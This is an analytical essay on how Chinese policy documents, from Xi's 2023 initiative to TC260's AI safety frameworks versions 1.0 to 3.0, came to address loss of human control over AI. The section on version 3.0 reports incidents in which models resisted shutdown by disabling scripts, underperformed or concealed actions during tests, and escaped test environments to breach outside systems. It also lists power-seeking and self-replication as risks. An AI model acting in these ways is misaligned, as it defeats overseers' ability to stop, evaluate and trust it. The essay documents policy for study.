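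The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in a history of China's AI safety institute, argues that senior Chinese figures helped make AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though a lower one than economic growth, by taking part in foreign forums and signing foreign statements, including the extinction statement. If so, the endorsement that mattered in 2023 came partly from internationally known scientists. This fits the dates better than a cue from the Politburo does, but the scientists' influence is still hard to separate from the effect of ChatGPT.

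## From Xi's governance initiative to the Third Plenum, October 2023 to August 2024

Several Chinese scientists had already signed warnings about AI catastrophe when Xi Jinping made his first detailed statement on AI governance in October 2023. Over the next ten months, China joined an international declaration on AI safety, Premier Li Qiang spoke of a red line at Davos, and the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety.

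### Xi's initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, in his opening speech at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas investment programme. The English text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), contains eleven proposals, many of them about relations between states. China wanted equal rights for all countries to develop AI, more influence for developing countries, and talks on an international governing body under the United Nations. It opposed "exclusive groups" and attempts to cut countries off from the AI supply chain.

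In the fifth proposal, which is mostly about testing, Xi's government asked "R&D entities", the organisations that develop AI, to make their systems more explainable and predictable, improve their data, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The proposal does not describe what might happen if human control failed. The introduction is graver. It mentions "unpredictable risks", and in the Chinese version it states that AI governance bears on the fate (*mingyun*) of all humanity. The translators softened "fate" to "future".

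The initiative was not binding. The words "we would like to suggest" introduce its proposals, which have no deadlines. It was still useful to writers inside China, who could now quote Xi on keeping AI under human control. Previously they had only an expert committee's norms from 2021. State media did not draw attention to that line at first. Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) presented the announcement as an open offer to the world, in contrast to American restrictions on technology.

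### The Bletchley Declaration

Two weeks later Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, represented China. RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, summed up his message in the headline *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), China and the other participants went further than Xi's initiative and came much closer to the scientists' language. They recognised that "unintended issues of control" could create substantial risks in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They also saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments promised to study the risks together, write policies suited to their own circumstances, support research and meet again, but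 they took on no binding duties.

Sheehan cautions that China had other reasons to sign. Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being left out of international rule-making, and signing let them keep taking part whether or not they feared runaway AI. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) stressed cooperation and the representation of developing countries. Officials could still cite the declaration at home, as Zhuang Mudi, a senior official in Shanghai's city government, did alongside Xi's initiative when opening a forum on frontier AI safety in July 2024 (Concordia AI, 2024).

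### Li Qiang at Davos

Li Qiang's remark at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January 2024 had the plainest wording of the three statements and the weakest official record. According to Caixin's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024), Li said that people must control machines, not be controlled by them. He also said that AI development must have a red line that nobody crosses, so that the technology benefits society. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, summarises this as Li calling human control a red line. That is a natural reading, though Caixin reported the two points separately.

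Li made the remark after his speech, during questions from Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder. The prepared text, *Davos 2024* (Li, 2024), mentions AI only in a list of technologies that China was adopting faster. The forum's selection of quotations, *From Sam Altman to António Guterres* (Whiting, 2024), includes Li calling AI a "double-edged sword" with risks to security and ethics. The English account by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) omits his comments about the red line and machines, and keeps only his general advice to put people first and guide AI towards the progress of civilisation.

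The ministry may have left out Premier Li's strongest words just to save space, since it gave his whole answer on AI half a sentence. But an editor who wanted to quote him safely would normally turn to an official account, and would not have found those words in this one.

### The months before the plenum

Chinese scientists and their foreign colleagues had used the term "red line" before Li did, in the Ditchley statement of October 2023. At their second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, they named five red lines for AI: replicating itself autonomously, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people. The signatories included Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, a leading start-up. In May Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the safety commitments that international developers made in Seoul.

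That month *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", the paper by Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and others that had first appeared the previous October. The risks listed in its abstract include "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Tsinghua University (2024) posted a full Chinese translation a week after publication. In June the head of Baichuan, another start-up, said at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference that AGI could cause human extinction, and compared it to nuclear bombs. The head of Moonshot AI raised the possibility of a model with its own intentions.

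### The World AI Conference, July 2024

The annual World AI Conference (WAIC) opened in Shanghai on 4 July, eleven days before the Third Plenum. This time it was also a "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance". Concordia AI counted 15 forums on safety or governance out of 107, up from 10 of 133 in 2023, so their share nearly doubled.

The official statements were cautious. Opening the conference, Li Qiang said AI raised challenges in law, security, employment and ethics, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024). He wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", but the ministry's report again mentions no red line.

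The conference then issued the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024). Its safety section starts with data security and privacy, then covers hacking, disinformation and terrorists' use of AI. The declaration evidently draws on Xi's initiative, repeating its request for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. But it omits the words just before that request, about keeping AI "always" under human control, and refers elsewhere to "human decision-making and supervision". China's own declaration is weaker on loss of control than the one it had signed in Britain. It commits participants to cooperate on rules and testing but creates no enforceable obligations.

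The experts at the conference were much more direct. *Xinmin Evening News* (2024), a Shanghai paper, reported that Yao described three kinds of risk: bigger versions of the internet's existing problems, social upheaval such as mass unemployment, and a threat to human survival. He said scientists cared more about the first and third. Raj Reddy, who like Yao has won the Turing Award, thought research should concentrate on making people more productive. At a Tsinghua forum the same day, Yao discussed "provably safe AGI", meaning AI with a mathematical guarantee of safety. The political scientist Gao Qiqi, who also spoke there, named loss of control as one of AI's three major risks, according to Tsinghua University's I-AIIG in *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024).

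Zhou Bowen, the new director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, said that AI capability was growing exponentially while safety work was scattered and usually came after the fact. Under his "45-degree law", the two should rise together, along the diagonal of a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. Safety could briefly lag or lead, but it should not lag for long, and leading for long would hold back industry. No common unit exists for measuring safety against capability, so the law works better as a slogan for shifting money and people than as a test of compliance. In the main hall, Zhou mentioned loss of control as something from science-fiction films, although he added that AI's risks were beginning to appear. At the smaller forum on frontier safety the next day, he listed loss of control among the dangers of approaching "SuperAI".

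Gao Wen also spoke at that smaller forum. According to Sheehan, who took part too, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. They disagreed more about timing than about the danger. Gao's talk was about the risks of AGI, and he recommended much the same countermeasures as in his 2021 paper with Huang Tiejun. Someone who expects AGI to take decades can support those measures without seeing a need for laboratories to reallocate their budgets this year.

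Even those who wanted more safety work disagreed about how much. Zhang Yaqin suggested devoting a tenth of AI research and development to it, and the legal scholar Ji Weidong supported a third. Xue Lan had co-signed the request for a third. On the opening day, he listed loss of control in *Wen Hui Bao* as one of frontier AI's technical challenges, but warned against regulation so far ahead of the technology that it would dampen the industry's expectations. His team's draft report, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI governance and the Chinese approach"), treats "existential risk to humanity" as a standard category of AI risk and notes that people find it hard to agree on what "safe and trustworthy" means.

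Shanghai AI Lab and a group of influential policy advisers also released the report "AI Safety as Global Public Goods". A public good is something that many people can use at once, such as a lighthouse, and private companies tend to supply too little of it because they can't charge everyone who benefits. The report argued that governments should therefore pay for risk-assessment tools and other results of safety research, and share them through an international network. In September, Yao, Zhang Yaqin and their foreign colleagues also called AI safety a "global public good" in Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024).

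Another Tsinghua institute proposed a more demanding policy in a text dated 6 July, asking governments to require registration of AI systems above certain capability levels and to immediately shut down every copy of a system that crossed a red line (Tsinghua University). No Chinese leader had endorsed such a rule, so by then the experts were doing more than elaborating on official phrases.

### The clause

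The Third Plenum met from 15 to 18 July and produced a long decision covering much of China's economic and social policy for the following years. Its call for AI safety supervision is only twelve characters long:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 |
| Official English translation | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| Sheehan's more literal translation | "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" |

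The Chinese word *jianguan* (监管) covers both supervision and regulation. "Oversight" could mean that officials only watch what companies do, whereas "regulation" suggests rules that companies must follow. *Zhidu* (制度), "system", has no plural form. The official translators' "systems" would fit a collection of existing registers and tests, while Sheehan's singular would better fit one new regime. The Chinese text allows either reading of both words.

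*Anquan* can mean either safety or security. Concordia AI noted that the plenum's official translators chose "safety", though they had preferred "security" in some earlier documents. The Shanghai Declaration had already used "AI safety" in English, but the foreign ministry's report of Li's speech that same day used "security and governance of AI". A translator's choice is also weak evidence of what the drafters meant in Chinese.

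The clause's position is further evidence of its meaning. It appears in the decision's national security section, in a subsection on what Sheehan translates as "public security governance". The subsection starts with emergency response and disaster relief, then covers food and drug safety, monitoring and early warning for biological hazards, and strengthening cybersecurity, with the AI clause immediately after. Officials who read the list in order would see AI as another source of large accidents.

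The Central Committee dealt with generative AI in a separate clause, where it asked for better mechanisms for developing and managing the technology. Sheehan concludes with confidence that the safety clause does not refer to the Party's worries about what chatbots write.

China Media Project traces the idea of a supervision system to Xi's initiative of October 2023, but the connection is looser than that suggests. Xi had proposed a system for testing AI by level of risk and, in a different paragraph, a "review and regulatory system" for the ethics of science and technology. The second phrase ends with the same four characters as the plenum's clause, 监管制度. The Central Committee then made the safety of AI itself the subject of regulation.

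The clause committed the Party and the government to building something, but gave no date, responsible agency or list of risks. Concordia AI expected them to implement it, given the plenum's authority, but could not say how. A national AI law was one possibility, but that July an official of the national legislature indicated a preference for adapting existing rules and making small additions.

### How officials explained it

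The Party published companion texts to help officials understand the decision, and a newspaper commentary and an interview with the country's chief internet regulator followed. They differ a good deal in what they treat as the danger:

| Text | Risks or aims it names | Risks from the most advanced models? |
|---|---|---|
| Official explainer | Employment, privacy, the norms of international relations | Not explicitly |
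| Study guide for officials | Development at the expense of safety | Indirectly, by praising the AI safety summits |
| *People's Daily* commentary | The safety and controllability of general-purpose large models | Yes |
| Interview with the CAC's director, 12 August | Leaked personal data, fake information, breaches of intellectual property | No |

All three items on the explainer's list were already in the State Council's 2017 plan, years before ChatGPT. If the explainer reused the plan's passage, its writers may not have thought very hard about what "AI safety" meant in 2024.

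The study guide attracted more attention abroad, including from *The Economist*, because of its editors. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, says that Xi edited it with other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership. The guide grouped AI with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. It also referred favourably to the European Union's AI legislation, the international safety summits and some American safety standards. Such praise for foreign rules is unusual in a text for Party officials, and the summits had dealt specifically with frontier AI.

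According to Concordia AI, the guide told officials that they must not sacrifice safety for development. It also called for "forward-looking prevention" and for keeping risks to a minimum, much as the 2017 plan had. The statement about sacrificing safety is firmer evidence of new urgency, since Chinese policy advisers more often quoted the Party as saying that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

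The *People's Daily* commentary called for research on "frontier safety technology", which is recognisably the subject Yao and Zhou had been discussing in Shanghai. The commentary is the least authoritative of the Party's own explanations.

Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's director, would play a large part in carrying out the clause. In an interview with Xinhua, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he put the development of Chinese large models and computing power first. On safety, he promised standards for testing and emergency response, and he wanted to prevent the kinds of misuse the CAC already policed. He did not mention loss of control, but the agency had not necessarily ignored it. Four weeks later TC260, the committee the CAC guides, published a framework that included loss of control, and a draft was very probably circulating by August.

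### Expert warnings or public order?

Sheehan argues that concern about extreme risks began among China's leading scientists and then reached the leadership, and the dates support this order. He notes that academics fill many of China's advisory bodies and officials consult them on policy, while company executives have less say than in the United States, which makes this route plausible. Xi's initiative also repeated the distinctive line about human control that a committee chaired by Xue Lan had written two years earlier, which is better evidence of influence than the dates alone.

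The plenum clause does not mention red lines, frontier models or human control, so it could have had a more ordinary purpose. The heading "public security" can suggest policing, and, as Ng points out, China's existing AI rules were mainly about social stability and data security. Zhuang's examples were fake news and leaked data. An official who knew only these things might reasonably have expected the new system to address the same concerns.

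Sheehan's view that the clause is about large-scale threats to the public, comparable to disasters or epidemics, fits the text better than the view that it is mainly about public order. If the Central Committee had been thinking mainly of public order, it would be odd to separate generative AI from the safety clause and put the clause beside medicines and biological hazards. Regulators supervise medicines because a faulty product can injure thousands of people before anyone notices.

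That reading is still far from loss of control. If AI running a power grid failed, or a criminal started an epidemic with a chatbot's help, the result would be a public disaster, but people would still be able to stop the AI. The scientists' warnings probably helped get AI onto a list of serious hazards, since there had been no AI accident on the scale of an epidemic. It is much less certain that the people who drafted the list shared the scientists' fear of losing control of AI. In 2025, *AI Safety in China* called the clause vague.

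### After 22 July

The decision became public on 22 July. If it had opened up the subject, new arguments should have followed, at least from the newspapers and officials who can publish quickly. Little of what came out by the end of August was new:

- On 26 July Beijing's city government published a plan for applying AI across the economy, with one paragraph on safety. It called for testing standards, checks on whether models were ethically aligned, and a system of risk warnings. The city had already supported model testing and alignment research in 2023, so the warning system was the main addition.
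- On 31 July Wu Shizhong, a former head of the state secrets administration, told a security conference that research on AI safety lagged far behind research on capability. Zhou had said the same at WAIC. Wu based the point on a survey of published papers, and it now came from someone with a career in state security.
- On 1 August an academic website published an article on China's approach to global governance. China Social Science Network's *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案 [Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance]* (2024) opens with three sentences taken almost word for word from Xi's initiative, which was nine months old.
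- In late August the CAC started a "self-discipline initiative" for companies on data security, model compliance and ethics.

The *People's Daily* commentary was the most significant of the follow-ups. It added little to the argument for research on the safety of advanced models, which was already familiar to specialists. But the argument gained prominence and authority because the Party's main newspaper was now presenting it as an interpretation of a Central Committee decision.

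The boldest state-media article of the summer appeared on 17 July, while the plenum was still meeting and five days before its decision was published. Xinhua discussed the danger that AI agents, systems that act on their own to complete tasks, might deceive people, get around safety measures and escape human control. It cited the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the *Science* paper by Yao, Hinton and Bengio. Xinhua's editors might have heard what the decision would contain, but the sources they used had all been available before the meeting began.

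## Loss of control in the national AI safety frameworks, 2024–2026

On 9 September 2024, seven weeks after the Third Plenum's call for AI safety supervision became public, TC260 published a national framework that described how people might lose control of AI. The committee has issued a new version every September since, and loss of control has become more prominent each time.

### One sentence in 2024

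TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists AI risks, followed by countermeasures and advice for developers, companies and users. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes it as non-binding guidance whose nearest American equivalent is the risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023.

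TC260 sorted the risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as algorithms that nobody can explain, poisoned training data and interrupted chip supplies. Application risks come from how people use AI, and the committee divided them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The ethical risks start with discrimination, followed by challenges to traditional views on employment, fertility and education, and end with "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". TC260 described this last risk in a single sentence, writing that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans.

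That entry is the last of 26 risks. By comparison, the risk that foreign governments might cut off China's AI supply chain gets three sentences. The first countermeasure for ethical risks is to filter training data and check outputs, which would do more to reduce discrimination than to stop an AI system from seeking power. The words "loss of control" also appear earlier in the list, where they describe systems that fail because of misuse or an outside attack.

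Still, the sentence is more specific than anything China's leaders had said. TC260 presented the framework as a way to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which did not describe how people could lose control of AI, so the committee must have found the details elsewhere. Self-replication and power-seeking were among the red lines that Chinese and foreign scientists had proposed in Beijing six months earlier, and Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun had written about machine consciousness in 2021. The resemblance shows that expert debate influenced the text, but not which experts did, since the drafters could equally have taken these ideas from foreign books.

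### The "leap" of 2025

TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. It explained in the preface that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" in the past year (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, *China Daily*). New models could reason better, and capable small models were free for anyone to download.

The passage on losing control now included a possible trigger. In Jiang's translation, the drafters could not exclude sudden "leaps" in intelligence, after which AI might do the things listed in version 1.0 and compete with humanity for control. In 2024 they had mentioned only AI's fast development. A leap would be harder for regulators to handle than fast development, because a committee that updates its advice once a year might get no warning. Gao and Huang had made a similar point about an intelligence explosion.

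The revised framework also gave loss of control more prominence. It added a third class of "derivative" risks, which covers AI's wider effects on society and the environment, from lost jobs to electricity use. It also added a fifth governing principle, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and states that people should keep the final decision. For extreme situations, the framework recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control", according to Sheehan and Singer.

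Version 2.0 also introduced five grades of risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European standards bodies, lists them as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on what a system is used for, how intelligent it is and how many people it affects. Because intelligence counts separately, a very capable model could in principle get a higher grade than a simple one doing the same job. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grades into a formal standard.

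The material on open models was also new. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. Weights are the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and anyone can download and change those of an open model. A flaw in a popular open model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own use. The only countermeasure was to assess better how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. The measures for loss of control also suit open models poorly. An operator can install a circuit breaker on a model that runs on its own servers, but a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

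One passage in the frameworks uses "loss of control" in a quite different sense, for a scenario in which the AI obeys its user. It describes the risk of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, because AI models learn from huge amounts of text and could pass dangerous parts of it to terrorists.

### Reported incidents in version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out on 14 September 2026. In the preface, the committee observed that AI was moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It also wrote that AI already showed a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn on their own and improve themselves recursively. It called for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this process would exceed people's ability to predict and control it.

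In 2024, loss of control appeared in the last entry of the risk list, as a purely future danger. By 2026 it was on the first page, and TC260 described part of it as already happening, though the committee still treated the outcome as an open question.

The risk list changed even more. Among the faults of AI models themselves, TC260 included "behaviour deviating from expectations", an entry that version 1.0 did not have. To finish a task, a model might break rules, obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside the entry describes three kinds of incident, which the committee attributes to industry reports:

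- Some models refused to stop after a user told them to shut down, and rewrote or disabled the script that would have stopped them.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation.
- Some exploited weaknesses in a test environment to raise their scores, got out of it and broke into real systems outside.

TC260 concluded that such behaviour could make safety tests less reliable and AI harder for people to operate or interrupt. This behaviour does not require self-awareness or a desire for power, because the models were pursuing tasks that people had given them. That makes the danger much easier for a standards committee to work on, because engineers can test whether a model obeys a shutdown command, but there is no agreed test for whether it has become conscious.

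The section on cyberattacks uses the same reasoning. An agent with a legitimate goal might decide by itself to attack a computer system in its way, and in serious cases cause widespread incidents without warning. AI agents also have their own appendix, which fills nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese version. TC260 had prepared for this earlier in 2026, when separate official guidelines also covered agents, with a report on agent security that proposed eight new standards. The report dealt mostly with leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Concordia AI saw some concern about human control in the report's proposals to limit agents' autonomy and let people intervene.

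By one Chinese expert's account, the 2025 principle on preventing loss of control was about runaway risks to human survival. The 2026 version of that principle gives runaway agents as its example. It is instead the first principle that mentions human survival, calling for prompt action when human survival, national security or the public interest is in danger. TC260 also wanted research on common rules for AI's "catastrophic risks", which version 1.0 did not include, but the same paragraph makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

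TC260 added an explanation of why open models are hard to control. Users can remove or weaken a model's safety mechanisms, and its developer cannot repair every copy. The committee balanced this by criticising closed models for having opaque safety rules that are hard for outsiders to audit. Most leading Chinese companies had released open models, so a harsher judgement of such models would have been awkward.

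| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Classes of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | The same three, with separate entries for agents and robots |
| Loss of control | One sentence, at the end of the risk list | A possible "leap" in intelligence, a new principle and an appendix that begins with human control | The preface, a principle, a fault of models themselves and a box of reported incidents |
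| Bodies named as taking part | TC260 | TC260, the national computer emergency centre, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei | TC260, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC technical centre |

### Who wrote the frameworks?

If the scientists who had warned of catastrophe also wrote these passages, anyone who later cited the frameworks was repeating the scientists' argument, now with official approval. The best information about the drafters concerns version 2.0. According to Sheehan and Singer, the CAC guided the project, and TC260 and the national computer emergency centre released it. Its acknowledgements include influential technical organisations close to the government, leading research laboratories, universities and companies. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, likewise describes the government working with research bodies and leading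 firms.

The official notice for version 3.0 names two institutions, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre. The notice is on Xinhua's website as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). Staff from both explained the new version on state television, in an item that China National Radio's website republished as 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What Framework 3.0 focuses on"). Wang Zhiwei of the CAC centre wanted regular tests for contaminated training data and for hidden backdoors in open-source components. Li Yangchun of the Academy described a system in which companies assess themselves, outsiders verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Neither mentioned AI escaping human control. If they are typical, the framework's drafters were mainly compliance specialists.

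These accounts name organisations, and a listed organisation may have contributed only a paragraph on data protection. The accounts therefore cannot show that Gao Wen, Andrew Yao or Zeng Yi wrote any part of the frameworks.

The frameworks' ideas are easier to trace than their drafters. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that July about losing control through recursive self-improvement, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference. TC260 put recursive self-improvement in its preface fourteen months later. In the summer of 2026, Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan were among the speakers at a Concordia AI forum in Shanghai that discussed the same subject. Zheng is the most interesting of them because he had access to the country's top leaders, but his lecture to the Politburo is not evidence that he helped draft for TC260.

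Foreign events are another explanation. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) connects the debate over AI's dangers with recent incidents in which agents escaped test environments and breached other systems. TC260's box describes similar incidents and cites the industry, not Chinese scientists, as its source. The committee might well have written that box even if no Chinese scientist had ever spoken about extinction.

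The frameworks evidently drew on experts' ideas, since the main arguments were public before TC260 adopted them. It remains unproven that the same people gave the warnings and then wrote the official text. Xue Lan's role in the 2021 "Ethical Norms" is a much clearer case.

### The commentaries and their readers

After releasing version 2.0, the CAC published expert commentaries to explain it. The boldest one reported in the press was by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and appeared on the CAC's official website. According to Jiang, Wang called the new version a "major leap" in the logic of governance, because its core aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang said the purpose was to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

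Wang also wrote that the framework went beyond familiar subjects such as "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation", the use of information to influence how people think. The commentary appeared on the regulator's own website, so it signalled to officials and companies that AI safety now covered much more than chatbot output.

Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, made a similar argument. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates because it had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Hong's two examples were weapons of mass destruction made with AI's help and AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour. Hong described the new principle as a guard against risks to human survival.

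These commentaries are among the more likely cases of cue-following, since they came after an official text, explained it and used its wording. But Zhou Bowen, the director of Wang's laboratory, had been calling for more safety research since at least July 2024, so the framework probably did not change many minds there. It did give Wang an occasion to write about human survival and a much more official place to publish.

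The press was slow to cover the commentaries. Jiang's article in *China Daily* appeared on 13 November, almost two months after the framework. It had a subheading on preventing loss of control and quoted Wang, Hong and the passage on leaps in intelligence. It also discussed at length Hong's view that the framework showed China's openness to international cooperation, so the article, written in English, seems aimed mainly at foreign readers.

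Chinese outlets covered version 3.0 much faster, but mostly by copying the official notice. The business outlet Yicai ran it almost word for word on the evening of the release, as 第一财经's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Xinhua's website reposted it from the CAC's WeChat account nine minutes later. The website of the Party journal *Qiushi* carried it the next morning, as 求是网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The notice does not mention loss of control. It does not mention agents either, so loss of control was probably left out because such notices are brief and general, not to hide the subject.

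State television interviewed Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, about the new version of the framework. The Hangzhou news site 杭州网 published part of the interview as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"), and *China Daily* printed excerpts as *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Wen explained that the new version treated agents and robots separately because agents' actions in virtual space could now affect the physical world. He said version 2.0 had added employment and ethical risks to the framework and set out principles for trustworthy AI. Wang, writing about version 2.0 a year earlier, had read it as addressing the survival of humanity.

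Foreign journalists were more interested in the alarming parts. Thorbecke used the "self-accelerating" warning in a column urging China and the United States to slow the AI race. Chinese viewers who relied on the television explainer would have learned about testing and compliance, but would have had to open the framework itself to read about models that resist shutdown.

### How much one paragraph can show

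These passages may reveal little about the leadership's priorities. The frameworks are not binding, and top leaders may not have read the last sentence of a standards committee's risk list. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and did not claim to know how the Party ranked them. They noted that China's binding AI rules had so far been mainly intended to control politically sensitive content, and they expected this to continue.

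Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC's annual updates to the framework also keep the agency influential in AI policy. A regulator that wants to stay important has an incentive to describe a growing number of dangers, which may partly explain why the frameworks gave loss of control more space.

Other state experts ranked the danger lower. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people could lose control of AGI but made it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. The think tank also tested AI coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), published the day after version 3.0, summarises the prevailing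 official view as being that AI is powerful but governable.

TC260 expanded its 2024 sentence on loss of control twice, made it a principle and connected it to reported behaviour, which is hard to explain as a formality. If the committee had left the sentence unchanged for two years, the sceptic would be right that it looked like an item included for completeness. The CAC had also flagged loss-of-control risks, according to a brief that Concordia AI published four days before version 3.0 appeared, so the concern was not confined to the committee.

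Non-binding texts can also have practical effects in China. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 issued a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted frontier risks in that winter's standards plans. Wen called version 3.0 a ruler that regulators could use to measure companies, even though it was not compulsory. Courts might eventually use it too, when deciding what a careful developer should have done. According to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, an opinion from China's top court in autumn 2026 makes liability for software-based generative AI depend on fault, and the official commentary says that developers' duty of care rises with a system's autonomy.

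The first standards from this process, however, do not support the view that officials had made loss of control a priority. Those in effect by October 2025 included rules on labelling AI-generated content, a long-standing interest of the CAC. A compulsory test of whether a model obeys a shutdown command would be much stronger evidence, and TC260's box already describes what such a test should look for.

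## Xi Jinping's warnings and the discussion around them, 2025–2026

While TC260 was expanding its passage on loss of control, China's top leaders also began to describe AI's dangers more plainly. At Davos on 21 January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, compared AI safety to the brakes of a car on a highway. Without control of the brakes, he said, a driver can't "step on the accelerator with confidence", in Concordia AI's translation. In this comparison, brakes let the driver go fast, so a listener could share Ding's concern without thinking that AI development should slow down.

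Ding also called unchecked international competition over AI a "grey rhino", a likely but neglected danger. Concordia AI noted that top officials rarely use this label, and that government action tended to follow when they applied it to finance. But Ding applied it to the race between countries, not to AI itself. His promise that China would not compete recklessly was also easy to hear as a criticism of the United States.

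Within weeks, the revised National Emergency Response Plan of 25 February listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo held a study session on building "a safer China", where it grouped AI with disasters, food and medicines, as the Third Plenum had. However, the government's annual work report in March added references to large models and robots but did not address AI safety.

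### The Politburo session of 25 April 2025

Before a Politburo study session, party officials choose a lecturer and work on the lecture with them, sometimes for three months, until it fits the general secretary's priorities. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, described this process after the April 2025 session on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had impressed the world with its models that winter, which would have left just enough time to organise a session in response.

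Xi spoke after the lecture. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) devotes six paragraphs to his speech. After a general introduction, Xi called for breakthroughs in basic research and for China to master high-end chips and foundational software. He then discussed AI's use in industry, taxes, procurement, education and talent. One paragraph is about risk, and the last is about international cooperation. The headline mentions self-reliance, applications and "orderly development".

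English translations have Xi calling both AI's opportunities and its risks "unprecedented". The Chinese, which Zhang Xin quoted in the Huanqiu opinion piece, calls the opportunities 前所未有 (*qiansuo weiyou*), "never before in existence", and the risks 前所未遇 (*qiansuo weiyu*), "never before encountered". In English, "unprecedented risks" sounds like the largest risks yet, whereas the Chinese mainly conveys that the risks are unfamiliar. The difference may be only stylistic, since official writers like paired phrases. Even so, according to AI Safety in China, the government had never used this phrase about AI before.

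Xi also called for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". This was much more specific than the plenum's twelve characters. The reference to emergency response also suggests a danger that could appear suddenly and get worse quickly, unlike a problem such as a biased hiring algorithm.

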